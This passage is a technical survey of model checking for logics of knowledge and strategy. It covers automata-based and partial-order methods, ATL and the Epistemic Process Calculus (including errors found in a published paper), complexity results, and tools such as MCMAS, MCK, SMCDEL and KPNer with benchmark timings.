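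In *Model Checking Temporal-Epistemic Logic Using Alternating Tree Automata*, Belardinelli, Jones and Lomuscio turn the formula into an automaton whose states are the formula's subformulas. They combine this automaton with the system to get a graph of pairs such as (b1, K_S q), which means that K_S q must hold at b1. This pair leads to (b1, q) and (n1, q), and both must succeed because the sender cannot distinguish b1 from n1. (n1, q) fails, so K_S q is false at b1. For "agent i considers φ possible", only one branch has to succeed.

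Some branches return to a pair they have already visited. If the formula requires something to happen eventually, such a loop counts as a failure, because the event could be postponed forever. For common knowledge, the loop counts as a success, because the search has found no state on it where the formula fails. The first kind of formula is a least fixed point, and common knowledge is a greatest fixed point.

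The method can stop before building the whole graph. Belardinelli and colleagues checked whether it is always common knowledge between two trains that at most one of them is in a tunnel. The claim is false in a model where trains can break down from the first step, and the checker needed only 53 nodes to refute it. The claim is true in the model without faults, where the checker had to build 563,027 nodes.

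### Reductions that change what agents know

Model checkers often leave out states that don't affect whether a temporal formula is true. If Alice performs a and Bob performs b independently, four states are reachable: neither has acted, only Alice has, only Bob has, and both have. Suppose the only basic fact is "Alice has acted". A partial order reduction can explore only one of the two orders, say b before a, and omit the state where only Alice has acted. In both the full and reduced models, the fact is false at first and eventually becomes true, so every temporal formula without a next-step operator keeps its truth value.

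However, the reduction changes what Bob knows. In the full system, he cannot tell at the start whether Alice has already acted, because the state where only she has acted looks the same to him as the initial state. The reduced system lacks that state, so he counts as knowing that she has not acted. A temporal operator depends only on future states, whereas K_Bob ranges over all reachable states, including those on runs that have already diverged from the actual run.

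Lomuscio and Penczek add a condition to prevent this. When the algorithm explores only some of the possible actions in a state, none of the actions it explores may change the local state of an agent whose knowledge the formula mentions. The condition rules out exploring b alone when the formula contains K_Bob. Exploring a alone would break an older condition, because a changes the basic fact.

In general, an agent can only gain knowledge of basic facts when reachable states are removed, and can only lose it when states are added. An abstraction that adds behaviour is therefore safe for showing that an agent always knows something, and one that removes behaviour is safe for showing that the agent may not know it. Neither is safe for formulas that combine knowledge and ignorance, such as "Ann knows that Bob does not know".

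How much a reduction saves depends on how many actions are irrelevant to the agents in the formula. Lomuscio and Penczek report that, for a requirement about one train's knowledge in a system of n trains sharing a tunnel, the reduced system has 3 + 4(n − 1) states. Ten trains therefore need 39 states instead of more than 2,048. For the dining cryptographers, the reduction saved almost nothing with branching-time formulas but a substantial amount with linear-time formulas, for which the algorithm does not have to narrow its choice to a single action.

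## Adding strategies to a calculus of knowledge

CTL can express that some run reaches a given state, or that all runs do, but not which agents' choices determine which run occurs. In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002) replace "on some run" and "on all runs" with a single operator. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the agents in group A have a strategy that makes φ true whatever the other agents do.

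### What a group can bring about

In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a temporal operator follows ⟨⟨A⟩⟩: X for "at the next step", F for "eventually", G for "always" or U for "until". In each state of a model, every agent chooses a move, and these moves together determine the next state.

In an example from Alur and colleagues, process a controls variable x and process b controls variable y. Both variables start false, and at each step a process can make its own variable true, after which the variable stays true. At the start, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F x is true, but ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F y is false because b may never change y. Neither process alone can ensure that x and y have the same value after the next step, but the two together can.

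The group of all agents controls every choice, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ means the same as EF φ. The empty group controls nothing, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G φ means the same as AG φ. The groups in between allow more precise requirements. For example, AG EF read is true even if processor a can read from memory only when the other processors cooperate, whereas AG ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read requires that a can get access whatever the others do.

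To compute ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ, a checker starts with the states where φ holds. It then repeatedly adds every state where the members of A have moves that lead into the set, whatever the others choose. Checking a formula takes time proportional to its length multiplied by the number of transitions. *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time* (van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2003) adds knowledge operators to form the logic ATEL, and checking still takes polynomial time. ATEL can express that agent a is able to tell b anything a knows: K_a φ → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F K_b φ.

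### The Epistemic Process Calculus

*Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled by Epistemic Process Calculus* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) combines these operators with a process language. Its Epistemic Process Calculus (EPC) extends value-passing CCS, in which ā⟨t⟩ sends the value t on channel a, and a(x) receives a value on that channel and substitutes it for x. The values can be data or pieces of knowledge. The term {P}_i represents agent i running process P. When agents i and j communicate, the label {τ}_{i,j} identifies them.

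A configuration (s,M) consists of a global state s and the agents' processes M. It can take a step only if the rules of the calculus allow M to take it and a separate transition relation allows the corresponding change to s. A function h_i gives agent i's epistemic state in each global state. The formula K_i φ is true at s if φ holds in every global state where h_i has the same value as at s. This is the truth condition for interpreted systems.

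The modeller must supply the global states, their transitions, the facts and the functions h_i. A process can send a formula, but whether the receiver then knows it depends on the modeller's choice of h_i. In Aldini and Fusco's language, by contrast, the rule for sending computes the receiver's new knowledge.

The logic for EPC, called ATLE, combines ATL's strategy operators with operators for individual, everyone's, distributed and common knowledge. To check a strategy operator, the published algorithm tries every partial strategy, which assigns the group's actions to some states and leaves the other states to the remaining agents. With two actions available in each of 30 states, there are 3³⁰ (about 200 trillion) partial strategies. Because these strategies can depend on the whole global state, a step-by-step computation like that of Alur and colleagues could avoid trying them all.

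The definitions of "eventually" and "until" are also wrong because they require a strategy to succeed against at least one behaviour of the remaining agents, when it should succeed against every behaviour.

### Two drones and a ground station

In the case study, a ground station orders two drones to attack a target, and each drone reports its strike to the station. Let q_i be "drone i has received the command" and p_i be "drone i has struck the target". The three epistemic states are es0 (unaware of a command), es1 (aware of the command) and es2 (aware of the command and of having attacked).

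| State | What has happened | True facts | Drone 0 | Drone 1 | Station |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | nothing | none | es0 | es0 | es0 |
| s1 | the station has sent the command | q₀, q₁ | es1 | es1 | es1 |
| s2 | drone 0 has struck | q₀, q₁, p₀ | es2 | es0 | es0 |
| s3 | drone 1 has struck | q₀, q₁, p₁ | es0 | es2 | es0 |
| s4 | both have struck | q₀, q₁, p₀, p₁ | es2 | es2 | es2 |

From s4, a new command leads back to s1. The paper's list of facts mistakenly swaps p₀ and p₁ at s2 and s3, and the table corrects this to match the transitions.

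At s1, drone 0 knows that it has received the command, because s1 is the only state where it is in es1. If drone 1 then strikes, the system moves to s3, where drone 0 is in es0, as at s0. Since q₀ is false at s0, K_0 q₀ is false at s3. Drone 0 has forgotten the command because another drone acted, even though its own process is still about to carry out that command.

The station forgets too. At s2 it has just received drone 0's report, but it cannot tell this state from s0, so it knows neither that drone 0 has struck nor that it sent a command. According to Yu and colleagues' table, only drone 0 is aware of p₀ at s2, although they explain one of their results by saying that the station is aware of it too.

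Such gaps can arise because the modeller assigns the epistemic states by hand and nothing ties them to the processes. If drone 0's local state were the process it has yet to run, that state would be the same at s1 and s3 but different at s0, so the drone would know q₀ at both s1 and s3. It would still forget the command after its own strike, when its process returns to the beginning, unless it had perfect recall.

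The printed processes do not produce these five states either. The communication rule pairs one sender with one receiver, so the command reaches only one drone. After that drone strikes, the system is stuck, because the station is waiting for another report and both drones are waiting for a command. A broadcast like the one in Aldini and Fusco's language would solve this.

Yu and colleagues check five formulas at s0. In the table, "all" stands for the group of both drones and the station.

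| Formula | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨all⟩⟩G C_all(q₁ → q₀) | All three can keep it common knowledge that if drone 1 has the command, so does drone 0 | true |
| ⟨⟨all⟩⟩X K_0 K_1 q₀ | They can ensure that at the next step drone 0 knows that drone 1 knows q₀ | true |
| ⟨⟨all⟩⟩F E_all p₀ | They can ensure that everyone eventually knows that drone 0 has struck | false |
| ⟨⟨all⟩⟩F D_all q₀ | They can ensure that q₀ eventually becomes distributed knowledge | true |
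| ⟨⟨drones⟩⟩F D_all q₀ | The two drones can ensure this without the station | false |

The last formula is false because the drones cannot make the station send the command. All five results are also correct under the standard definitions of group knowledge, so they do not show that ATLE defines two of its operators differently.

### Where ATLE departs from the standard definitions

ATLE counts φ as distributed knowledge if at least one member of the group knows it. This definition excludes facts the members could work out only by pooling their information. Suppose the system is at s2, where only drone 0 has struck. Drone 0 cannot rule out s4, where both have struck, and drone 1 cannot rule out s0, where neither has. Neither drone knows that only drone 0 has struck, but s2 is the only state both consider possible, so they have distributed knowledge of that fact under the standard definition.

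ATLE defines common knowledge with the transitive closure of each agent's relation separately, instead of the closure of their union. Each relation is an equivalence relation, so its closure adds nothing, and "common knowledge" means only that everyone knows. At s4, all three agents know q₀. But at s4 drone 0 cannot rule out s2, and at s2 drone 1 cannot rule out s0, where q₀ is false. Drone 0 therefore does not know that drone 1 knows q₀, but ATLE still counts q₀ as common knowledge.

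The printed routine for K_i has a different fault. It loops over the states that agent i cannot distinguish from the current one, but it evaluates φ at the current state each time instead of at those states. It therefore returns true for K_i φ whenever φ is true. The routines for group knowledge call this one, so they have the same fault.

| Formula and state | Standard definition | ATLE's definition | Printed routine |
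|---|---|---|---|
| K_0 q₀ at s3 | false | false | true |
| D_drones(p₀ ∧ ¬p₁) at s2 | true | false | true |
| C_all q₀ at s4 | false | true | true |

The program that produced the published results probably did not have this fault. Yu and colleagues report that ⟨⟨all⟩⟩F E_all p₀ is false, but if the routine for "eventually" searches all reachable states, the printed version would evaluate p₀ as true at s4 and return true for the whole formula. The labelling procedure in the previous section avoids this fault.

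### Having a strategy without knowing which one

Drone 0 supposedly cannot tell s0 from s3, but it can strike only at s3, so it could tell them apart if it knew which actions were available. Dima and Ţiplea (2011), in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, therefore require an agent to have the same available actions in all states it cannot tell apart. The agent's strategy must also be uniform, meaning that it chooses the same action after histories that look the same to the agent. ATLE has neither requirement, and the original ATEL does not require uniform strategies.

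Uniformity alone does not guarantee that an agent can use its strategy. *Constructive Knowledge* gives the example of a robber in front of a safe whose owner has set the code to 23087. Suppose the robber has one attempt, and compare the situation before and after the owner sets the code:

| What the strategy must satisfy | Before the owner sets the code | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | exists: "type whatever code the owner sets" | exists |
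| Uniform | does not exist | exists: "type 23087" |
| Uniform, and the robber knows that it works | does not exist | does not exist |

Once the code is set, the robber knows that some uniform strategy opens the safe, because one exists for each possible code. The formula K_robber ⟨⟨robber⟩⟩F open is therefore true even with uniform strategies, although the robber does not know which code to type. To express practical ability, a logic must require a single strategy that succeeds from every state the agent considers possible. This is the subjective reading of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, while the objective reading requires success only from the actual state.

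*A Temporal Logic of Strategic Knowledge* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014) expresses both readings with ordinary knowledge operators by treating each agent's strategy as an additional agent. The robber's knowledge given its own plan is then the distributed knowledge of the robber and its strategy. In the subjective sense, the robber can open the safe if, for some strategy, the two have distributed knowledge that the safe will open.

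The method can also express what an agent learns from knowing another agent's strategy. In one example, a payment processor overwrites a customer's card number with a random number once the merchant acknowledges payment. If the merchant does not respond in time, the customer is told that the transaction is complete, but the card number stays in memory. An attacker who copies the stored number normally cannot tell whether it is real. If the attacker knows that the merchant's strategy is never to acknowledge payment, it can conclude that the number is real.

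### The cost of checking strategies

Model checking ATL is undecidable when several agents must cooperate using uniform strategies with perfect recall. Alur and colleagues stated this based on unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis, and Dima and Ţiplea published the first formal proof. In their construction, agents 1 and 2 must keep a fact "ok" true, while agent 3 chooses between branches. Each cell of a Turing machine's tape corresponds to one history, with separator histories between the cells.

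Agent 1 cannot tell some cells from the separators next to them, and agent 2 cannot tell those separators from the cells on their other side. Each agent must choose the same action in histories it cannot tell apart, so an action at one cell carries information to the next. The agents can keep "ok" true only by simulating the machine step by step, and ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ok is true exactly when the machine never halts.

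Checking is decidable again if no group has more than one member. For the turn-based games that Alur and colleagues study, it is then EXPTIME-complete, so it can take exponential time. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, also obtain decidable cases for larger groups, for example when the agents' observations form a hierarchy. ATL\* extends ATL by allowing any LTL formula after ⟨⟨A⟩⟩.

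If strategies depend only on the current observation, a finite system has only finitely many of them, so checking is decidable. When the system is given as an explicit graph, an algorithm can guess one action for each observation and verify the resulting strategy in polynomial time, which puts ATL model checking in P^NP.

He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, determine how much harder checking becomes for uniform strategies without memory when the input is a compact description with variables instead of an explicit graph:

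| Logic | Explicit graph | Compact description |
|---|---|---|
| One step only, objective reading | polynomial time | PSPACE |
| One step only, subjective reading | between NP and P^NP | P^NEXP |
| ATL, either reading | P^NP | P^NEXP |
| ATL\*, either reading | PSPACE | P^NEXP |
| Strategy logic with knowledge | PSPACE | AEXP(poly) |

P^NEXP is like P^NP, except that the algorithm calls a solver that can guess and check solutions of exponential size. It appears here because a strategy may have to specify actions for exponentially many observations. Formulas in strategy logic can also refer to strategies by name and alternate between "for some strategy" and "for every strategy". AEXP(poly) allows exponential time and polynomially many such alternations.

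The two readings differ sharply when a formula concerns only the next step. Under the objective reading, only the group's actions in the current state matter, and any permitted choice there can be part of a uniform strategy. Under the subjective reading, the same strategy must work in every state that some member considers possible. A compactly described model can have exponentially many such states, and the members may observe different parts of them.

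The results for ATL and ATL\* under the objective reading correct a 2015 paper that classified both problems as NEXP-complete. He and colleagues found errors in both halves of its proof. The hardness argument used a one-step formula, for which checking is only PSPACE-complete, and the upper-bound argument established only AEXP(poly).

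## Tools and their measured performance

Most tools that check statements about knowledge take a description of agents or an epistemic model as input, not a process term. To use them, someone with a process-calculus model has to translate it and specify what each agent observes.

### MCMAS and MCK

MCMAS is an open-source model checker that uses decision diagrams to verify interpreted systems. Its input language, ISPL, describes each agent by its variables, its actions, a protocol that lists the actions possible in each local state, and rules for how the variables change (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015). In every step, all agents and a special agent for the environment act at the same time.

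MCMAS checks formulas that can combine CTL, ATL's strategy operators and all the usual knowledge operators. Agents have only their current observations, so the modeller must use variables to store anything they need to remember. The tool reports whether each formula is true and can often produce a counterexample if it is false, or a run that shows why it is true.

Such a run can contain a strategy. In one puzzle, a general races his three horses against a king's three, and each of the king's horses beats the general's horse of the same class. The king runs his horses from fastest to slowest. MCMAS confirms that the general can win, and its output shows that he does so by running his slowest horse in the first race, which he loses, and then winning the other two.

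MCK, from the University of New South Wales, lets the user choose a memory assumption for each formula. In *MCK*, Gammie and van der Meyden describe a robot that starts at position 0 and moves forward one position per step, with a sensor that can be wrong by one. The robot should stop between positions 2 and 4, and it halts when the sensor shows at least 3. They check whether the robot knows it is in this region exactly when the sensor shows at least 3.

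The answer is yes under present observation. Under perfect recall with a clock, the answer is no after two steps, because the robot can count its moves and knows it is at position 2 even if the sensor shows 1.

UNSW's *MCK 1.1.0 User Manual* (2014) dates MCK's first release to 2003. Early versions supported perfect recall only with "next step" operators, and Lomuscio and colleagues found in 2015 that perfect recall still worked for only one agent. UNSW's *Model Checking Knowledge* now also lists perfect recall without a clock, bounded checking and a version that runs in a browser.

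MCK can also turn knowledge-based programs into ordinary ones, according to *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025). The designer leaves a placeholder for a condition such as "agent i knows φ", and MCK computes an equivalent condition on i's local variables. If agents have a clock, the programs MCK accepts have exactly one solution.

### SMCDEL and DEMO

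SMCDEL checks dynamic epistemic logic. This input, adapted from an example by Gattinger, in *SMCDEL*, describes the three muddy children:

```
VARS 1,2,3
LAW  Top
OBS  ann:   2,3
     bob:   1,3
     carol: 1,2
WHERE?
  [ ! (1|2|3) ] ann knows whether 1
```

Variable 1 means that Ann is muddy, 2 that Bob is, and 3 that Carol is. The law specifies which combinations are possible, and Top allows all of them, so there are eight worlds. The next three lines list the variables each child can see. The query returns the worlds in which Ann knows whether she is muddy after the father announces that at least one child is.

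The output is `[]` and `[1]`. Each pair of brackets lists the variables that are true in one world. In `[1]`, only Ann is muddy, and she sees two clean foreheads. In `[]`, nobody is muddy, so the announcement would be false and the formula is trivially true.

To compute whether Ann knows that she is muddy, SMCDEL adds the announcement to the law and tries both values of 1, the variable Ann cannot see. She knows that she is muddy if (1 ∨ 2 ∨ 3) → 1 holds for both. It always holds when 1 is true. When 1 is false, it holds only if 2 and 3 are false too, so Ann knows that she is muddy exactly when the other two are clean.

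SMCDEL's ready-made program supports only S5 with public announcements. To model private messages and mistaken beliefs, the modeller has to use SMCDEL as a Haskell library. SMCDEL's formulas spell out the sequence of events, so it does not search a protocol's possible runs as MCMAS does.

DEMO, an older checker by Jan van Eijck, is also written in Haskell but lists every world explicitly. The user supplies a Kripke model and action models, and DEMO computes the product updates. The SMCDEL modules listed on Hackage, the Haskell package archive, include a version of DEMO for S5.

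### VerICS and the prototype for PAi

VerICS uses a SAT solver to search for runs of limited length. It supports CTL with knowledge as well as real-time properties, and its input format suits people who already model real-time systems. According to Lomuscio and colleagues, VerICS and MCMAS have been compared, and each does better in some scenarios.

Only the prototype for PAi takes process terms with audiences. Dechesne and colleagues describe it as implemented in the rewriting system Maude. In 2007, they still left checking formulas of the epistemic mu-calculus Eµ on the resulting transition systems to future work, but Dechesne and Mousavi later used a prototype to check the protocol with two diners.

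The evidence of recent work on these tools varies:

| Tool | How it represents knowledge | Evidence of recent work |
|---|---|---|
| MCK | a choice of memory assumptions | new synthesis features in a 2025 paper |
| SMCDEL | observed variables, updated by events | version 1.3.0, April 2024 |
| MCMAS | equal local states | version 1.3.0, no date given |
| DEMO | relations between listed worlds, updated by events | included in SMCDEL |
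| VerICS | equal local states | extension described in 2015 |
| PAi prototype | histories that look the same | used in a 2013 paper |

MCK therefore has the clearest evidence of development in 2025. The release date for SMCDEL comes from Hackage's *smcdel* (2024), and Behnke and colleagues cited the same version in November 2025. Imperial College London still offers MCMAS for download, but its graphical interface requires Java 7, released in 2011.

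### Starting from a process term

None of the maintained tools in the table directly takes both a process term and a knowledge formula. Yu and colleagues give an algorithm that does, but the modeller must supply the epistemic states and correct the printed routine for K_i. The extended SLMC of Toninho and Caires also accepts processes, but its K operator means that an agent can derive a message.

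A more general method is to generate the state graph first:

1. Generate the LTS from the process term, for example with the process-algebra toolset mCRL2.
2. Work out which reachable states each agent cannot tell apart.
3. Add this information to the graph as extra arrows, and use an ordinary mu-calculus checker.

The third step works because K_i φ and [α]φ both require φ to hold wherever their arrows lead. One can add an extra node for each class of states that agent i cannot tell apart, with an arrow in_i from each member to the node and an arrow out_i from the node back to each member. K_i φ then becomes [in_i][out_i]φ. A class of 1,000 states needs 2,000 arrows this way, whereas linking every pair directly would take a million.

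For the bit transmission protocol, this adds seven nodes and 24 arrows to the six states. A loop labelled p at every state where the bit is 1 lets formulas refer to that fact. "The sender knows that the receiver knows the bit is 1" then becomes

[in_S][out_S][in_R][out_R]⟨p⟩true.

This is false at b1, where the bit has arrived but no acknowledgement has. The sender's arrows lead from b1 to n1, where nothing has arrived, and the receiver's arrows lead from n1 to n0, where the bit is 0. Operators such as "after any action" must exclude the added arrows. Otherwise, "eventually" could follow an arrow between states that an agent cannot tell apart instead of a step of the protocol.

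Dechesne and colleagues expected that existing tools could be reused for Eµ, and that adding a reversed copy of each protocol transition would let them handle its past operators too.

The second step usually needs human judgement, because an ordinary process term does not specify what agents observe. In PAi, however, a script can compute the classes from the audiences and public appearances. In CCS, the modeller might let each agent see only the process it has yet to run, so the agent has no other memory. The modeller must also supply any facts the formulas mention.

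The same graph can be translated into ISPL for MCMAS. The environment stores the number of the current state, its actions are the arrows, and each agent has one variable that records its current class. This needs some adjustments:

- States where the process has finished need a loop, because ISPL requires a next step from every state.
- Arrows with the same label need different action names if they lead from one state to different states.
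- CTL formulas do not name actions, so a variable has to record the latest one. ⟨a⟩φ then becomes EX(last = a ∧ φ), where EX means "at some next state".

Generating the whole graph first brings back the state explosion that decision diagrams are meant to avoid. The alternative is to translate each process into its own ISPL agent. Since all ISPL agents act at once, each needs an idle action, and the environment must choose which process moves or which two communicate.

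Lomuscio and colleagues describe compilers that do such work automatically, one for security protocols written in CAPSL and another for web services written in WS-BPEL. In a software procurement case with about a million states, MCMAS took a few seconds to check properties such as whether the client, as long as it keeps to the contract, knows that either the system is installed correctly or a penalty will apply to a third party.

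### Avoiding the knowledge operator

A designer can sometimes use a checker that lacks knowledge operators, such as NuSMV, by replacing K_i φ with a condition on what agent i can see. NuSMV is still maintained, and FBK's *NuSMV* page lists version 2.7.1, released in September 2025.

In the bit protocol, the sender can see t (an acknowledgement has arrived), and κ (the receiver knows the bit) is true exactly when the bit has arrived. So if AG(t → κ) is true, the sender knows κ whenever t holds.

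Proving that an agent does not know something takes more work. To show that a sender with bit 1 and no acknowledgement does not know κ, one uses NuSMV to check that no reachable state has bit 1, no acknowledgement and κ false. This check must fail, and so must a similar check for bit 0. In general, every local state needs its own check. Gammie and van der Meyden note that the number of temporal formulas can explode when knowledge operators occur negatively, and that MCK avoids this by handling knowledge operators directly.

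For vote privacy and anonymity, a designer can instead check whether two processes are equivalent, using DEEPSEC for the applied pi-calculus or FDR for CSP. If the check succeeds, the corresponding knowledge formula holds, but the formula may still hold if the check fails.

### Twelve hundred cryptographers

The largest model in these benchmarks comes from KPNer, a checker for Petri nets. A Petri net has places that can hold tokens and transitions that move them. Parts of the net can act independently, as in a process calculus.

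He and Liu (2020), in *Petri Net Based Symbolic Model Checking for Computation Tree Logic of Knowledge*, add "knowledge places" to Petri nets, each labelled with the agents who can see it. An agent cannot tell two states apart if the same knowledge places visible to it hold tokens in both. The designer decides where to put these places, so KPNer does not derive agents' observations automatically either.

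He, Liu and Zhou (2023) report in *Petri-Net-Based Model Checking for Privacy-Critical Multiagent Systems* that KPNer verified two formulas for the dining cryptographers protocol with 1,200 participants in 13.7 hours, on a PC with an Intel Core i5-9400F processor and 16 GB of memory. The first formula is the usual anonymity requirement, applied to cryptographer 1. The second states that if the employer paid, this is common knowledge among the cryptographers after all the announcements.

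Choosing an order for the variables took 32 minutes, generating the states took 88 minutes, and checking the formulas took 11.7 hours.

The reported number of states, about 10^1080, is an estimate, because the decision diagram library could not count the states of models this large. The counts for smaller models grow by roughly nine orders of magnitude for every ten cryptographers, which gives 10^1080 for 1,200 cryptographers. But the growth slows slightly, and extrapolating from the rate measured between 30 and 40 cryptographers would give about 10^1063.

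He and Liu compared KPNer with MCMAS on a version where the cryptographers act in a fixed order, because agents cannot act independently in ISPL. KPNer reached 600 cryptographers on this version in 13.2 hours. The table also includes tests by Lomuscio and colleagues, who checked only the first formula and used an older machine with an AMD Phenom 9600B processor and 8 GB of memory. MCTK is a NuSMV-based checker for knowledge.

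| Cryptographers | KPNer (He and Liu) | MCMAS (He and Liu) | MCMAS (Lomuscio and colleagues) | MCK (Lomuscio and colleagues) | MCTK (Lomuscio and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 s | 2.2 s | 0.09 s | 75 s | 0.13 s |
| 20 | 0.6 s | 9.9 s | 0.7 s | 13.3 h | 35 s |
| 30 | 1.8 s | over 12 h | 1.5 s | over 24 h | 2.9 s |
| 36 | 3.1 s | 4.3 h | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| 40 | 4.3 s | over 12 h | 5.1 s | over 24 h | 21 s |
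| 100 | 133 s | over 12 h | not tested | not tested | not tested |

In He and Liu's test with 36 cryptographers, MCMAS took 4.3 hours, but only 28 seconds of that was for checking the formulas. It used the rest to build the model, including all its transitions and indistinguishability relations. KPNer computes only the relations that a formula needs, which He and Liu give as one reason for its speed.

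### Why the times do not give a ranking

With 30 cryptographers, MCMAS took 1.5 seconds in one study but had not finished after 12 hours in the other, although the second study used a newer machine. The extra formula cannot explain the difference, because MCMAS had not finished building the model in the second study. The two studies described the protocol differently in ISPL, and MCMAS also reorders its variables as it runs. MCMAS finished in under two minutes with 32 cryptographers but did not finish with 30 or 34, and He and Liu blame the reordering for these erratic times.

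KPNer's performance also depends on the order of its variables. When He and Liu replaced their ordering method with one used by another Petri net tool, KPNer took 57 minutes instead of 0.14 seconds for ten cryptographers acting independently, and ran out of memory for 20. But the replacement was faster when the cryptographers acted in a fixed order, taking 4.1 hours instead of 13.2 for 600 of them.

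The protocol's regular structure also makes it unusually easy to scale up. Since only neighbours share coins, a decision diagram that reads the variables one cryptographer at a time needs to keep only a few bits, such as the latest coin, whether anyone has paid so far, and whether the number of "different" announcements is odd. With a good variable order, the diagram can grow roughly in proportion to the number of cryptographers, while the number of states grows exponentially. The memory KPNer used for its diagrams rose from 17 MB with 10 cryptographers to only 436 MB with 1,200.

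Other models take much longer to check for their size. Lomuscio and colleagues also tested MCMAS on formulas without knowledge operators. MCMAS took 51 minutes to check a model of 250 cryptographers with 2,253 Boolean variables, but almost five hours to check a game with 14 cards and only 129 variables. It checked the horse-racing puzzle in less than four minutes with 40 horses but took 41 minutes with 35, because the larger model happened to be more regular.

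Differences between the logics can also affect speed. *ATL\*AS* (2025) presents a strategy checker that found a fair scheduler up to 10,000 times as fast as an extension of MCMAS did. The paper attributes this partly to better algorithms and partly to the checker's simpler logic.

For a designer with a less regular protocol, the results for web services and business processes are probably a better guide than those for the dining cryptographers. Lomuscio and colleagues report that MCMAS handled service and process models with up to 10^12 states without difficulty.
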